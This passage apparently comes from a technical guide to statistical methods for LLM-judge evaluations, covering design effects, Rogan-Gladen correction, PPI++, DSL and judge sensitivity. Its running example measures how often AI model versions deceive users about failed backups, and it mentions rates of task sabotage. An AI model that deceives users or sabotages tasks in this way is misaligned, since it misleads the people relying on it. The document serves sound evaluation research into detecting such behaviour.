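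A related problem in human raters is the *halo effect*, in which a rater's overall impression influences the scores for separate qualities. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured it for model judges and people marking the same school essays, after allowing for good writers' tendency to be good at several things at once. On one set of essays, the median judge had a halo of 0.19, and the two human raters had halos of 0.36 and 0.47. On another, the judge had 0.37 and the people had 0.53 and 0.59. Giving both questions to one human rater would therefore be no safer. The exact values mean little outside the study, because the same people's halos ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 under a different calibration.

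The best protection is to take one of the two variables from a source other than a judge, such as the tool log. Using a different judge for each question removes errors specific to one model, but a curt transcript may still cause errors in both judges' labels. Ludwig and colleagues expect labels from different models to be correlated because the models' training data overlap. Such correlation also limits methods that use several automated measurements to correct one another, such as the one in *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026), because they need nearly independent errors.

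### Six scores on one scenario are not six observations

Battaglia and colleagues' finding that standard errors are about right applies when the observations are independent. In automated evaluations they often aren't, and the confidence intervals can then be too narrow as well as centred on the wrong value.

In the Petri 2.0 experiment described earlier, two auditors and three judges gave each target six scores per scenario, or 1,086 in all. A scenario that strongly tempts a model to deceive will tend to raise all six scores. The *design effect* measures how much this inflates the variance of an average:

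design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of scores per scenario, and ρ is the correlation between two scores from the same scenario. With six scores and a correlation of 0.5:

1 + (6 − 1) × 0.5 = 3.5

The 1,086 scores carry about as much information as 1,086 / 3.5, or 310, independent ones. Standard errors should be √3.5, or 1.87, times those from a calculation that ignores the scenarios. For a behaviour present in 30% of the scores, the 95% interval is ±0.051 instead of ±0.027. Extra judges would hardly help, because at this correlation the scores on one scenario can never carry more information than two independent scores.

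The correlation of 0.5 is an illustration, averaged over different kinds of pairs. Judges who read the same conversation should agree more than judges who read different auditors' conversations. If the correlations were 0.8 and 0.3 respectively, the average over the 15 possible pairs would be 0.5. Repeated scores from one judge on one transcript can be even more strongly correlated. The Claude judges in the Bloom study almost never changed their scores, and five nearly identical scores give little more information than one. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) includes this correlation in its model of repeated labels. However, one version assumes that a judge's errors don't differ between the groups in an experiment, and evaluators often need to find out whether they do.

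The design effect applies to a single model's rate. When models A and B face the same scenarios, much of the shared difficulty cancels, so the uncertainty in their difference depends on how much that difference varies across scenarios. An analysis that treats every score as independent may then give an interval that is too wide.

*Clustered standard errors* deal with both situations. To compute them, we add up the residuals within each scenario and measure how much the totals vary between scenarios, instead of treating each score's residual as separate evidence. This changes the estimated uncertainty of the coefficients but not the coefficients themselves. Ludwig and colleagues clustered by both date and company in the headline example, because headlines from the same day reflect the same market news and headlines about the same company reflect how that company is doing.

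A *multilevel model*, also called a hierarchical model, builds the grouping into the regression. Each scenario gets its own offset, and the model estimates how widely the offsets vary. It pulls the estimate for a scenario with few runs towards the average, which makes better use of sparse data. Transcripts or auditors can have their own offsets too. Google's *LearnLM* (2024), which tested AI tutors, used such models because each participant tried every system several times and each expert rated every system several times. Treating those ratings as independent would have made the results look more certain than they were.

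Neither method removes bias. If a judge is too lenient towards B in every scenario, the scenarios will give similar results, and the interval will be narrow but centred on the wrong value.

### Many runs, few models

The same arithmetic applies to models. Suppose an evaluator tests five open-weight and five closed models, with 1,000 runs each, to find out whether open-weight models deceive more. The average deception rate is 25%, and models typically differ from it by about 6 percentage points. The correlation between two runs of the same model is then only about 0.02, but with 1,000 runs per model the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.02, or about 21. The 10,000 runs therefore provide less information than 500 independent runs would.

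The question is about two kinds of model, and the evaluator has only five examples of each. More runs would measure these ten models more precisely, but even with unlimited runs and a perfect judge, the 95% interval for the difference would extend about 0.09 either way. Clustered standard errors are unreliable with only ten clusters, so it is simpler and safer to calculate one rate per model and compare the ten rates. The small number of models isn't a problem for the developer's original question, which is about A and B themselves.

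### Controlling for a consequence

Controlling for transcript length can remove a real effect of the configuration, because the configuration partly determines length. An evaluator might add length to the regression to make the comparison fairer, since judges may react to it.

Suppose 40% of A's transcripts and 80% of B's are short. Both versions deceive in 15% of short transcripts and 40% of long ones:

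A: 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.30

B: 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.20

These are the true rates from the running example. Among transcripts of similar length, the two versions have equal rates, so a regression that includes length gives a coefficient of zero for the version. But B deceives fewer owners overall, perhaps because it says less that could be false. A business owner choosing between the two would want to know the total difference of 0.10.

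The first regression in this section has the same flaw. B may leave fewer backups missing because it deceives less, and controlling for deception removes that part of its advantage from b₁. A developer who wants to estimate the whole effect of a version should leave out deception, length, the number of tool calls and anything else the target produces during the run. Features of the scenario that exist before the run are safe to include.

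To correct for a judge's length bias, the developer has to separate the effect of length on the target's behavior from its effect on the judge. The judge's labels alone mix the two effects, and leaving length out of the regression does not solve the problem.

### Skewed Score: modelling the judge and the target together

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, propose a way to separate such effects. The researchers, at the UK AI Security Institute, put both the target and the grader into one regression, where a grader is either a person or a judge. An analyst can then compare the targets and check the graders in the same analysis. For scores from 1 to 10, the model is:

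score ~ OrderedLogistic(φ, c)

φ = β₀ + β₁(grader) + β₂ × target + β₃(grader, target)

In this model, each score reflects a position φ on a continuous hidden scale, which the cutpoints c divide into ten scores. The step from 2 to 3 therefore need not be as large as the step from 8 to 9. The term β₁ captures how generous each grader is, β₂ the difference between the targets, and β₃ any effect specific to one grader's scores for one target. The model is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each term.

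The paper follows a fictional researcher, Florence, through simulated examples:

- Florence and a judge score the same 100 answers, half from each of two models. The judge is stricter than Florence, but model A still comes out ahead.
- A second judge joins, so that there is one from each model's family. Judge A tends to favour model A, although the ranges overlap and the evidence for self-preference is weak.
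- Three people and three judges score the answers. A multilevel version estimates an average for people and an average for judges, and shows which judge is closest to the people.
- Krippendorff's alpha between the graders is below zero. It rises substantially once Florence removes each grader's overall generosity, so most of the disagreement came from strictness and not from inconsistent judgement.

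The last example shows an advantage over the agreement statistics described earlier, which can't distinguish these causes. But all the data are simulated, so the examples show what the method can detect and provide no evidence about how real judges behave. The institute's open-source package, HiBayES, includes all the models in the paper and can add offsets for scenarios or groups of related questions in the same way.

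The framework can also estimate separately how each grader's scores change with answer length. If the judge's scores rise with length and the human scores do not, the judge is probably rewarding length itself. If both rise equally, the longer answers may be better.

### Why the interaction needs human labels

The term β₃ is an *interaction*, meaning that the gap between the targets depends on who is grading. It looks like a direct measure of favouritism, but on its own it only shows that the graders differ. Suppose two judges give these average scores:

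| | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Judge B | 7 | 7 | 0 |

Judge A might be favouring its own model, but it is equally possible that model A is two points better and judge B's bias towards model B cancels the difference. The interaction is 2 − 0 = 2 in both cases. If human raters give model A 7 and model B 7, judge A is biased, and if they give 8 and 6, judge B is. If they give 7.5 and 6.5, each judge favours its own model by one point.

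The gap between the scores a single judge gives its own answers and those it gives others doesn't reliably measure its bias either. Spiliopoulou and colleagues simulated one judge with a fixed self-preference and varied only the quality of its own answers. Its scores looked fair when those answers were worse than the others, and the gap was much larger than the bias when they were better. The Skewed Score model has a similar ambiguity, because a lead for model A could belong to β₂ or be spread across the β₃ terms, and the data alone don't determine the split. An analyst should therefore compare one grader's gap with another's, as in the table, instead of reading a single β₃ term as bias.

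Human scores make that comparison informative because they provide a gap between the models to check the judges against. This assumes the raters have no preference between the models, so they should not know which model wrote what. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three raters scored work that people had produced with GPT and Claude models, without knowing which model was used or seeing the judge's scores. The judge's scores followed the human consensus more closely for Claude's outputs than for GPT's.

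Checking for an interaction in average scores could miss a difference like that, because a judge can be right on average for both models and still sort one model's transcripts less accurately. If the developer then used the judge's labels as a predictor, the estimated effect would shrink more for that model than for the other.

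## How can a sample of human labels correct the result?

The developer's rewritten judge labels 41% of A's transcripts and 34% of B's as deceptive, while the true rates are 30% and 20%. The misclassification equation given earlier calculates the labelled rate from the true rate and the judge's sensitivity and specificity. A developer who can estimate sensitivity and specificity from human labels can therefore solve the equation for the true rate.

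### Working back from the labelled rate

The result is the *Rogan-Gladen estimator*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

corrected rate = (labelled rate + specificity − 1) / J

With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, J is 0.70, and the estimator recovers both true rates:

A: (0.41 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.70 = 0.30

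B: (0.34 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.70 = 0.20

In practice the developer has only estimates of the judge's error rates. Suppose human raters have identified 100 deceptive and 100 honest transcripts from each version, and the judge labelled 90 of the deceptive ones and 80 of the honest ones correctly. Lee and colleagues combine the uncertainty from the runs with the uncertainty from these human labels:

variance ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

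Here p is the labelled rate from n runs and θ is the corrected rate. The specificity q₀ comes from m₀ honest transcripts, and the sensitivity q₁ from m₁ deceptive ones. For A, with 1,000 runs:

(0.000242 + 0.000784 + 0.000081) / 0.49 = 0.00226

The square root is 0.048, so the 95% interval is 0.30 ± 0.09. The middle term is the largest because most of A's transcripts are honest, and a small error in the estimated false-alarm rate affects all of them. Even with unlimited runs, the interval would be ±0.08.

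To compare the versions, the developer adds their variances, which gives a gap of 0.10 ± 0.14. That interval includes zero, so this design can't establish which version deceives more. But if the judge's error rates are the same on both versions, one calibration set can serve for both. The specificity then cancels out of the difference, leaving:

gap = (0.41 − 0.34) / 0.70 = 0.10 ± 0.06

Half the human labels now give less than half the uncertainty, as long as the assumption of equal error rates is right.

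In their published interval, Lee and colleagues also add one correct and one incorrect label to each calibration sample, to avoid overconfidence when the samples are small. They simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 test items and 200 calibration items. The usual interval around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected interval did about 95% of the time. They then tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. For six older models, the intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 0.18 to 0.27 wide.

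The same approach works for scales with more than two values, but it needs many more labels because there are more error rates to estimate. A yes-or-no judge has two, while a judge using a ten-point scale has 90. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rarely used categories or assuming that most errors fall on neighbouring scores.

### When human labels alone would do better

If the raters had labelled 200 random transcripts from A, and the developer had ignored the judge, the interval would have been ±0.06 instead of ±0.09. The Rogan-Gladen estimator uses the human labels only to measure the judge and discards their direct evidence of how often A deceives.

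Finding 100 deceptive transcripts would also require raters to label about 330 of A's transcripts and 500 of B's, if they read at random. Those labels alone would be enough to estimate the gap to within ±0.06, without any assumption about the judge. The estimator makes more sense when a calibration set already exists, for instance from an earlier version.

Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge gives a narrower interval than the same number of human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and the judged runs are unlimited, J must exceed 0.71 for a behaviour present in half the runs, where the judge helps most, 0.78 for one present in 20% of runs, and 0.92 for one present in 5%. Whether a judge is good enough evidently depends as much on the task as on the judge. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came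 close, but the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, another test of answer quality.

A developer who does use the estimator can narrow the interval by choosing how many human labels of each class to collect. Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of about ten deceptive and ten honest transcripts, which gives rough estimates of the judge's error rates. They then divide the remaining labels according to:

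m₀ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √κ × m₁

where κ is the judge's error rate on honest transcripts divided by its error rate on deceptive ones. For A, κ is 0.2 / 0.1, or 2, so the developer should collect about twice as many honest transcripts as deceptive ones. With 134 honest and 66 deceptive transcripts, the interval shrinks from ±0.093 to ±0.086. This is a modest gain, and it depends on being able to find transcripts of a particular class.

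### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) starts from the human labels and uses the judge to improve on them. Raters label a random sample of transcripts, and the judge labels all of them. If the judge flags more transcripts in the sample than elsewhere, the sample probably contains more deception than usual, and the developer can adjust for that. The original method makes this adjustment in full, which can leave the result less precise than the human labels alone when the judge is inaccurate. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight λ to prevent this. For a simple rate:

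estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate elsewhere − judge's rate in the sample)

When λ is 0, the judge has no influence. When λ is 1, this is the original method.

Suppose raters label 200 of A's 1,000 transcripts and, by chance, 33% of them are deceptive. The judge flags 43% of the sample and 40.5% of the other 800. With λ at 0.49, the estimate is:

0.33 + 0.49 × (0.405 − 0.43) = 0.318

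The judge's labels move the estimate towards the true rate of 30%, even though the judge itself flagged 41% of items, because its overall tendency to flag too much cancels out in the subtraction.

The developer calculates λ from the data. Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that, with unlimited judged transcripts, the best value is about θ(1 − θ)J / [p(1 − p)]. For A this gives 0.61, and having only 800 other transcripts lowers it to 0.49. As J approaches zero, so does λ, and PPI++ relies increasingly on the human labels alone. The Rogan-Gladen estimator divides by J, so its interval widens instead. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.55, J would be 0.10, and the same 1,000 runs and 200 human labels would give a Rogan-Gladen interval for A of about ±0.80. The PPI++ interval would be ±0.06, the same as without the judge.

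The table compares the approaches for 1,000 runs per version, using the developer's actual judge and treating the runs as independent.

| Method | Human labels | Margin on A's rate | Margin on the gap | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 200 random transcripts per version | ±0.06 | ±0.08 | The sample is random |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibration | 100 deceptive and 100 honest per version | ±0.09 | ±0.14 | Each version's error rates are the same in the calibration set and in the runs |
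| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | 100 deceptive and 100 honest in total | ±0.09 | ±0.06 | Error rates are the same on A and B |
| PPI++ | 200 random transcripts per version | ±0.05 | ±0.07 | The sample from each version is random |

PPI++ makes no assumption about the judge's errors. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) calls this the method's central strength, because a large model's errors are hard to characterise. The paper also notes that, in large samples, adding the judge's labels never makes a PPI++ estimate less precise.

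But the original PPI method requires the human-labelled transcripts to come from the same population as the rest. If the developer applied it to A using the 100 deceptive and 100 honest transcripts, the estimate would be 0.36, because half of that set is deceptive by design. If the developer used a random sample from A to correct B, the estimate for B would be 0.23 instead of 0.20, even if the judge had the same error rates on both versions. Lee and colleagues emphasise that the Rogan-Gladen estimator stays unbiased in both cases, because it assumes only that the judge's error rates are the same in the labelled sample and the rest, not that the share of deceptive transcripts is the same.

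That advantage disappears if the error rates change along with the mix. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the rates separately for groups such as short and long transcripts, correcting each group's result and then combining them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true- and false-positive rates into a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate, and also has a version in which the judge's performance can vary between groups. Each extra group needs its own human labels.

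With either method, the interval should also account for runs being grouped by scenario. A *bootstrap* can do this by redrawing the data at random many times, repeating the whole correction each time and measuring how much the result varies. Fiedler redraws each test question together with both models' answers, which keeps the answers paired. The developer should similarly redraw whole scenarios, and should spread the human labels across them.

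### One calibration set for two models

A company that releases a model every month would need to label only one set of transcripts if it shared a calibration set across models. Fiedler's study examines what happens when the judge's error rates differ slightly between two models.

If the developer measures the judge on B's transcripts and uses the result to correct A's rate, the error in A's corrected rate is:

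[θ × (A's sensitivity − B's sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (A's specificity − B's specificity)] / B's J

where θ is A's true rate. In an earlier example, the judge's specificity was 0.95 on A and 0.8 on B, with the same sensitivity on both. The error is then −0.7 × 0.15 / 0.7, or −0.15, so A's corrected rate is 0.15 instead of 0.30, and the gap between A and B is −0.05. The uncorrected gap was −0.035. The correction has made a wrong answer worse, because dividing by J magnifies the mismatch along with the real difference.

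PPI++ does not avoid this problem. Fiedler proves that if PPI++ uses a calibration set from another model, its weight λ must equal 1/J to remove the bias from the different mix, which makes PPI++ the same as the Rogan-Gladen estimator. The weight then grows as the judge gets worse, reaching 10 when J is 0.10.

Fiedler first tested the methods in simulations with a true gap of 0.05 between two models. In one set, J was 0.05 higher on the second model than on the first, and Fiedler varied the judge's overall quality. The shared Rogan-Gladen intervals missed the true gap too often even at moderate J. In the other set, J on the first model was 0.3, and Fiedler raised the difference in J between the models from zero to 0.3. With no difference, the raw gap was only 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015. When the difference reached 0.3, shared calibration had a larger bias than the raw labels, and its intervals contained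 the true gap less often. Separate Rogan-Gladen calibration avoided much of the bias, but its estimates were very noisy. PPI++ performed well in both sets.

The real-data test used MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, with its answer key in place of human raters. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two small open models with similar scores, answered questions in four subjects. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the right answer. The test used a random third of the questions for calibration and treated accuracy on the rest as the true value.

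For shared calibration, Fiedler used only Qwen's calibration answers, as though Qwen were an established model and Gemma 3 a new one with no budget for labels. PPI++ used the same total number of labels, half of them for each model's answers, and separate Rogan-Gladen calibration used twice as many. The table gives Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, with Mistral Large as the judge. An asterisk marks an estimate whose 95% interval excludes the true gap.

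| Subject | True gap | Raw labels | Rogan-Gladen, shared | Rogan-Gladen, separate | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.003 | −0.046* | −0.089* | −0.037 | −0.009 |
| Biology | +0.048 | −0.127* | −0.330* | −0.002 | +0.149* |
| Law | +0.026 | +0.025 | +0.126 | −0.130 | +0.011 |
| Engineering | +0.012 | +0.093* | +0.208* | −0.073 | +0.044 |

In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, but it came out well behind on the raw labels and much further behind after shared calibration, with an interval from −0.493 to −0.194. The judge, Mistral Large, had accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. Its J was 0.38 on Qwen and 0.09 on Gemma 3, where it was barely better than chance. Separate calibration gave an interval from −0.635 to +0.528, which reflects the uncertainty but is too wide to show which model was better. The results with Gemma 4 31B as the judge were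 similar, at −0.115 for the raw labels and −0.218 for shared calibration.

With both judges, PPI++ gave the gap the right sign but made it too large, and three of its four biology intervals excluded the true gap. Doubling the number of labels narrowed the interval but barely changed the estimate. The random split is probably part of the reason. With J at 0.09, λ for Gemma 3 would be below 0.1, so the PPI++ estimate of Gemma 3's accuracy, 0.81, must be close to its accuracy on the calibration questions. Its accuracy on the test questions was 0.77. The calibration third seems to have contained questions that happened to suit Gemma 3, and the judge's labels were too inaccurate to reveal much of this difference. Fiedler made only one split, so the results don't show how often PPI++ would be this far off.

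The mathematics result is more worrying in some ways because it came with less warning. J was between 0.40 and 0.67, and the difference in J between the two models was not statistically clear for either judge. Shared calibration still gave Qwen a confident lead when it had practically none. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimate of Gemma 3's accuracy was 0.073 too low. By the formula above, the mismatch in error rates accounts for 0.054 of that.

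In law, by contrast, the raw gap between the two models' accuracies was almost exactly right, but only because the labels happened to overstate both by nearly the same amount. The models scored 72% and 70% by the labels, but their true accuracies were 33% and 31%.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J, both with intervals. A clear difference rules out shared calibration, but the mathematics case shows that failing to find a clear difference does not justify shared calibration. When J is low, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of searching for an estimator with a better-looking answer. The two models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and hiding the final answer made the judges' task unnecessarily hard. A current judge with full information would probably have a higher J, but one model's outputs can still be easier for it to judge than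 the other's.

To compare A and B, the developer would do best to label a random sample from each version and use PPI++. Shared calibration could save money over a long series of small changes to one model, as long as the developer rechecks the error rates whenever a change might affect how the transcripts read.

### Correcting a regression

In the regression on missing backups, the judge's errors in labelling deception halved its estimated effect. PPI++ can correct regressions in which the judge supplied the outcome. So can *design-based supervised learning* (DSL), which *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced for social scientists who label large collections of text. DSL gives every transcript a corrected label:

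if raters labelled it: prediction + (human label − prediction) / π

if they did not: prediction

Here π is the probability that the transcript would go to the raters. The developer gets the prediction from a small statistical model trained on the human-labelled transcripts, using the automated label and facts such as the version and system prompt. To stop a transcript's own human label from influencing its prediction, the developer splits the transcripts into, say, five parts and makes the predictions for each part with a model trained on the other four.

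Take a deceptive transcript with a prediction of 0.6 and a one-in-five chance of going to the raters. Four times out of five its corrected label is 0.6. Otherwise it is 0.6 + 0.4 / 0.2, or 2.6. The average is:

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 2.6 = 1

A corrected label of 2.6 makes no sense for a single transcript, but the average of the corrected labels over many transcripts is unbiased, however bad the judge's predictions are. Worse predictions make the corrected labels noisier and the confidence intervals wider.

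This only works if the developer knows π. Suppose the raters chose what to read and picked suspicious-looking transcripts like this one 40% of the time, while the developer still divided by 0.2. The average would be 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 2.6, or 1.4, and the regression would overstate deception wherever transcripts look suspicious. The developer can still send more of the flagged transcripts to the raters, as long as it selects them at random with probabilities it records.

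Every transcript must have some chance of being selected for human labelling. If raters read only the transcripts that the judge flagged, they would never see the 30 of A's 300 deceptive transcripts that it cleared, and no formula could correct for their absence.

The 2023 paper covers only labelled outcomes, but deception is a predictor in the backup regression. Using 2.6 as a predictor would not work, because a regression squares its predictors and multiplies them together, and squaring a label that is right on average gives a value that is wrong on average. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, describe a version that corrects each transcript's contribution to the regression equations. The developer first calculates every contribution with the predicted label. For transcripts that raters have read, the developer recalculates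 the contribution with the human label, subtracts the first result from the second, divides the difference by π, and adds this to the first result.

On 18 text-classification tasks, the 2023 paper found little bias and confidence intervals that contained the true value about as often as they should. The method's main limitation is that any mistake the raters share with the judge stays in the corrected result, and the confidence interval doesn't account for it. PPI++ and the Rogan-Gladen estimator have the same limitation because they also correct the judge towards the raters.

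### Keeping the judge's probabilities

A judge can also give a probability, such as 70% likely to be deceptive, instead of a yes or no. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) tested whether these probabilities help. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B read news sentences, online comments and reports of protests, and gave each text a probability for every category. Wang and Li then ran each regression twice, once with the probabilities and once with only the most likely category from the same output.

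The probabilities gave smaller errors in only five of the nine combinations of model and dataset without human labels, but in all nine when human labels were used to correct them. Errors fell by 3% to 21% with a PPI-style correction and by 1% to 4% with DSL. Using probabilities with DSL reduced the number of human labels needed by about 6% to 12% on the news sentences and 7% to 11% on the protests at small budgets, but by 0% to 6% on the comments. That gain is small, but storing the probabilities takes no extra work.

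The PPI-style correction in this study used the judge's output at full weight. With ordinary labels on the online comments, it gave larger errors than the human labels alone for all three models, the problem λ is meant to prevent. DSL always gave smaller errors than the human labels alone.

Correcting a good judge's labels with very few human labels can move an estimate further from the truth. On the protest reports, the uncorrected regressions were off by 3.4 to 4.1 percentage points, and those corrected with DSL by 4.1 to 4.4. The models' labels were good enough there that their bias mattered less than the noise from having only 450 human labels. However, an evaluator could not have known this without the human labels, and the uncorrected results come with no valid interval.

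### How many human labels can a judge save?

With unlimited judged transcripts, PPI++ needs 1 − ρ² times as many human labels to reach the same precision as human labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between the human and automated labels. For the developer's judge on version A, ρ² is 0.43, so 200 human labels used with PPI++ give the same precision as about 350 used alone.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no debiasing method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. The savings in their experiments were smaller still.

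The condition compares how often the judge labels an answer correctly with how often the target answers correctly. A judge that marked every answer as correct would be right as often as the target, so the limit applies to judges that do no better than this guess. That guess is hard to beat when the target is a new model that answers nearly everything correctly, which is why the paper places the problem at the frontier.

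The limit does not apply to deception in the backup scenarios, because the developer's judge is right 83% of the time, while labelling all of A's transcripts as honest would be right 70% of the time. A judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 would make each human label worth between four and five labels used alone. Such a judge need not be more capable than the target, because its input includes the tool log and the fact that the developer rigged the backup to fail.

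The limit does apply to rare behaviours. If a model sabotages its task in 2% of runs, a judge that never flags anything is right 98% of the time. The judge in the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95, is right 95% of the time and would reduce the number of human labels needed by only about 23%. Random human labels are also least informative for rare behaviours.

Shared calibration gave the developer a narrower interval from half the labels, apparently avoiding the limit, because it adds an assumption about the judge that the labels do not establish.

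### Correcting without human labels

Some researchers try to do without human labels by comparing the answers of several imperfect judges. Three yes-or-no judges can produce eight patterns of answers, such as yes-yes-no, and the shares of these patterns provide seven independent numbers. If the judges' errors are independent, there are also seven unknowns: the true rate and each judge's sensitivity and specificity. The developer can solve for all of them if there is reason to believe that at least one judge is better than chance. Otherwise, the solution could have "deceptive" and "honest" swapped.

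Independence here means that, among deceptive transcripts, one judge's mistake makes another judge no more or less likely to make the same mistake, and likewise among honest ones. Language models with overlapping training data are unlikely to meet this condition. Suppose a third of A's deceptive transcripts are subtle evasions that all three judges treat exactly like honest ones. The method would then estimate A's deception rate as 0.20 instead of 0.30. The patterns of answers would still fit the model perfectly, because the judges are independent about the blatant lies. Adding more judges with the same blind spot would not help. If B's deceptions were all blatant, the estimated gap between the versions would vanish.

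Egami and Shin weaken the assumption by requiring errors to be independent only among transcripts that share the same measured features, such as length, language or a numerical summary of the text. Their method can allow for all judges making more errors on long transcripts, but not for an unmeasured shared cause of error, such as how subtle the deception is. Subtlety is hard to measure without knowing which transcripts are deceptive.

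The paper recommends using models from different families and randomly varying their prompts. With more than three judges, there are more patterns of labels than unknowns, so a developer can test whether the independence assumption fits the data, although that test would miss the shared blind spot described above. Adding a nearly uninformative judge can make the estimate less precise. Egami and Shin also discuss combining this method with human labels when some are available.

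*When Predictions Become Regressors* offers another way to correct for errors in labelled predictors. It measures the same quantity on separate random splits of the data and uses one measurement as an *instrument* for the other, which means the regression uses only what the two measurements share. If their errors are unrelated, they share only the true quantity. In a reanalysis of speeches in the German parliament, this correction increased most of the estimated effects of gendered language by 50% to 100%.

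The method removes random variation in a model's output and treats the model's average output as the truth. A judge that always mistakes a curt reply for deception makes the same mistake in every split, so the correction doesn't remove it. Judges as consistent as the Claude models in the Bloom study have little random error for the method to remove.

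## How much do results depend on which judge is used, and when it changes?

The corrections in the previous section apply to one judge, meaning one model with one prompt. The developer chose that judge from many reasonable candidates and will have to replace it if its provider withdraws the model. Both the initial choice and a later replacement can change an evaluation's result, even if the transcripts stay the same.

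### How often the choice of judge changes the conclusion

The largest test of how much results depend on the judge comes from social science, where researchers increasingly use language models to label texts. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets. One task was to decide whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. The models ranged from very small ones to GPT-4o and produced 13 million labels, using five to seven prompts per task.

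The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses comparing how common a label is in two groups of texts, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran every test with the original labels, mostly from people, and again with each set of automated labels, and counted how often the conclusion changed.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B | Random labels |
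|---|---|---|---|
| Found a difference where the original labels showed none | 26% | 26% | 8% |
| Missed a difference | 32% | 59% | 93% |
| Found a difference in the wrong direction | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| Overall | 31% | 50% | 53% |

The overall figure gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference. For GPT-4o it is the average of 26% and 36% (32% plus 4%). The other large models did about as well, so even the best models tested led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. When GPT-4o found a real difference, it estimated the size to within 10% of the original in only 2.7% of cases.

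These are average risks for a researcher who picks a reasonable prompt and accepts the result. A researcher looking for a particular answer could get wrong results far more often by trying different models and prompts. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where there was no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases and reversed it in 68.3%. Each hypothesis had at least 90 combinations to try, so a few false positives are expected. But even with only the seven best models, a false positive was still possible for 69.7% of the hypotheses where there was no real difference.

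Errors were most common near the usual significance threshold, p = 0.05, where the false-positive rate approached 70%. Some of these errors are unavoidable. If the original labels give p = 0.051, relabelling just one or two texts can push the result below 0.05, which the study counts as a false positive. However, errors were also common well away from the threshold.

High accuracy did not reliably prevent wrong conclusions. On one task, a model with an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 is an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) led to the wrong conclusion 16% of the time. Yang and Wang found something similar when they had eight models rescore essays from a trial of a literacy programme. The human scores gave an effect of 0.44, and the models' scores gave effects from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores did not give the effect closest to 0.44. Yang and Wang also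 reanalysed a study of Russian state television, in which human labels had linked officials more with good economic news than with bad. Labels from two of the eight models reversed that finding.

### Twenty-one remedies

Baumann and colleagues also tested whether a limited number of human labels could prevent these errors. They compared three ways of choosing texts for people to label: at random, by the model's stated confidence, or by a prediction of where the model had gone wrong. They also compared three uses of the human labels: alone, as replacements for the automated labels on the same texts, or to correct the regression. For methods that included automated labels, they tried three ways of choosing the model. That makes 3 methods with human labels alone and 18 with both kinds, or 21 in all.

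The false-positive rate was about 10% when the analysis used only 100 human labels. It was between 30% and 38% when human labels merely replaced some of the automated ones, even though these analyses used far more texts. Replacing 100 of 10,000 automated labels leaves the other 99% in place, along with their errors.

A low false-positive rate is not enough by itself, because small samples seldom produce a significant difference of any kind. The random labels in the table had a false-positive rate of only 8% but missed nearly all the real differences.

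The two statistical corrections, design-based supervised learning (DSL, described in the previous section) and confidence-driven inference, had the same trade-off. Confidence-driven inference has people label more of the texts that the model probably mislabelled, then adjusts for this uneven selection. With 100 human labels, it reduced false positives to the intended 5%. But the corrections missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences than the uncorrected mixture did, because a valid confidence interval around a noisy estimate is wide and often includes zero.

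On average, 1,000 human labels alone, with an overall error rate of about 20%, did better than any method that used automated labels. This may not hold for better judges. In Wang and Li's study described earlier, which used newer models, DSL always gave smaller errors than human labels alone. Baumann and colleagues did not test PPI++, which reduces the judge's weight when its labels are uninformative.

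### From social science texts to AI transcripts

Comparing deception in versions A and B is the same kind of test as comparing two parties' manifestos. Both comparisons risk labelling errors that affect the two groups unevenly, and nothing about AI transcripts prevents this.

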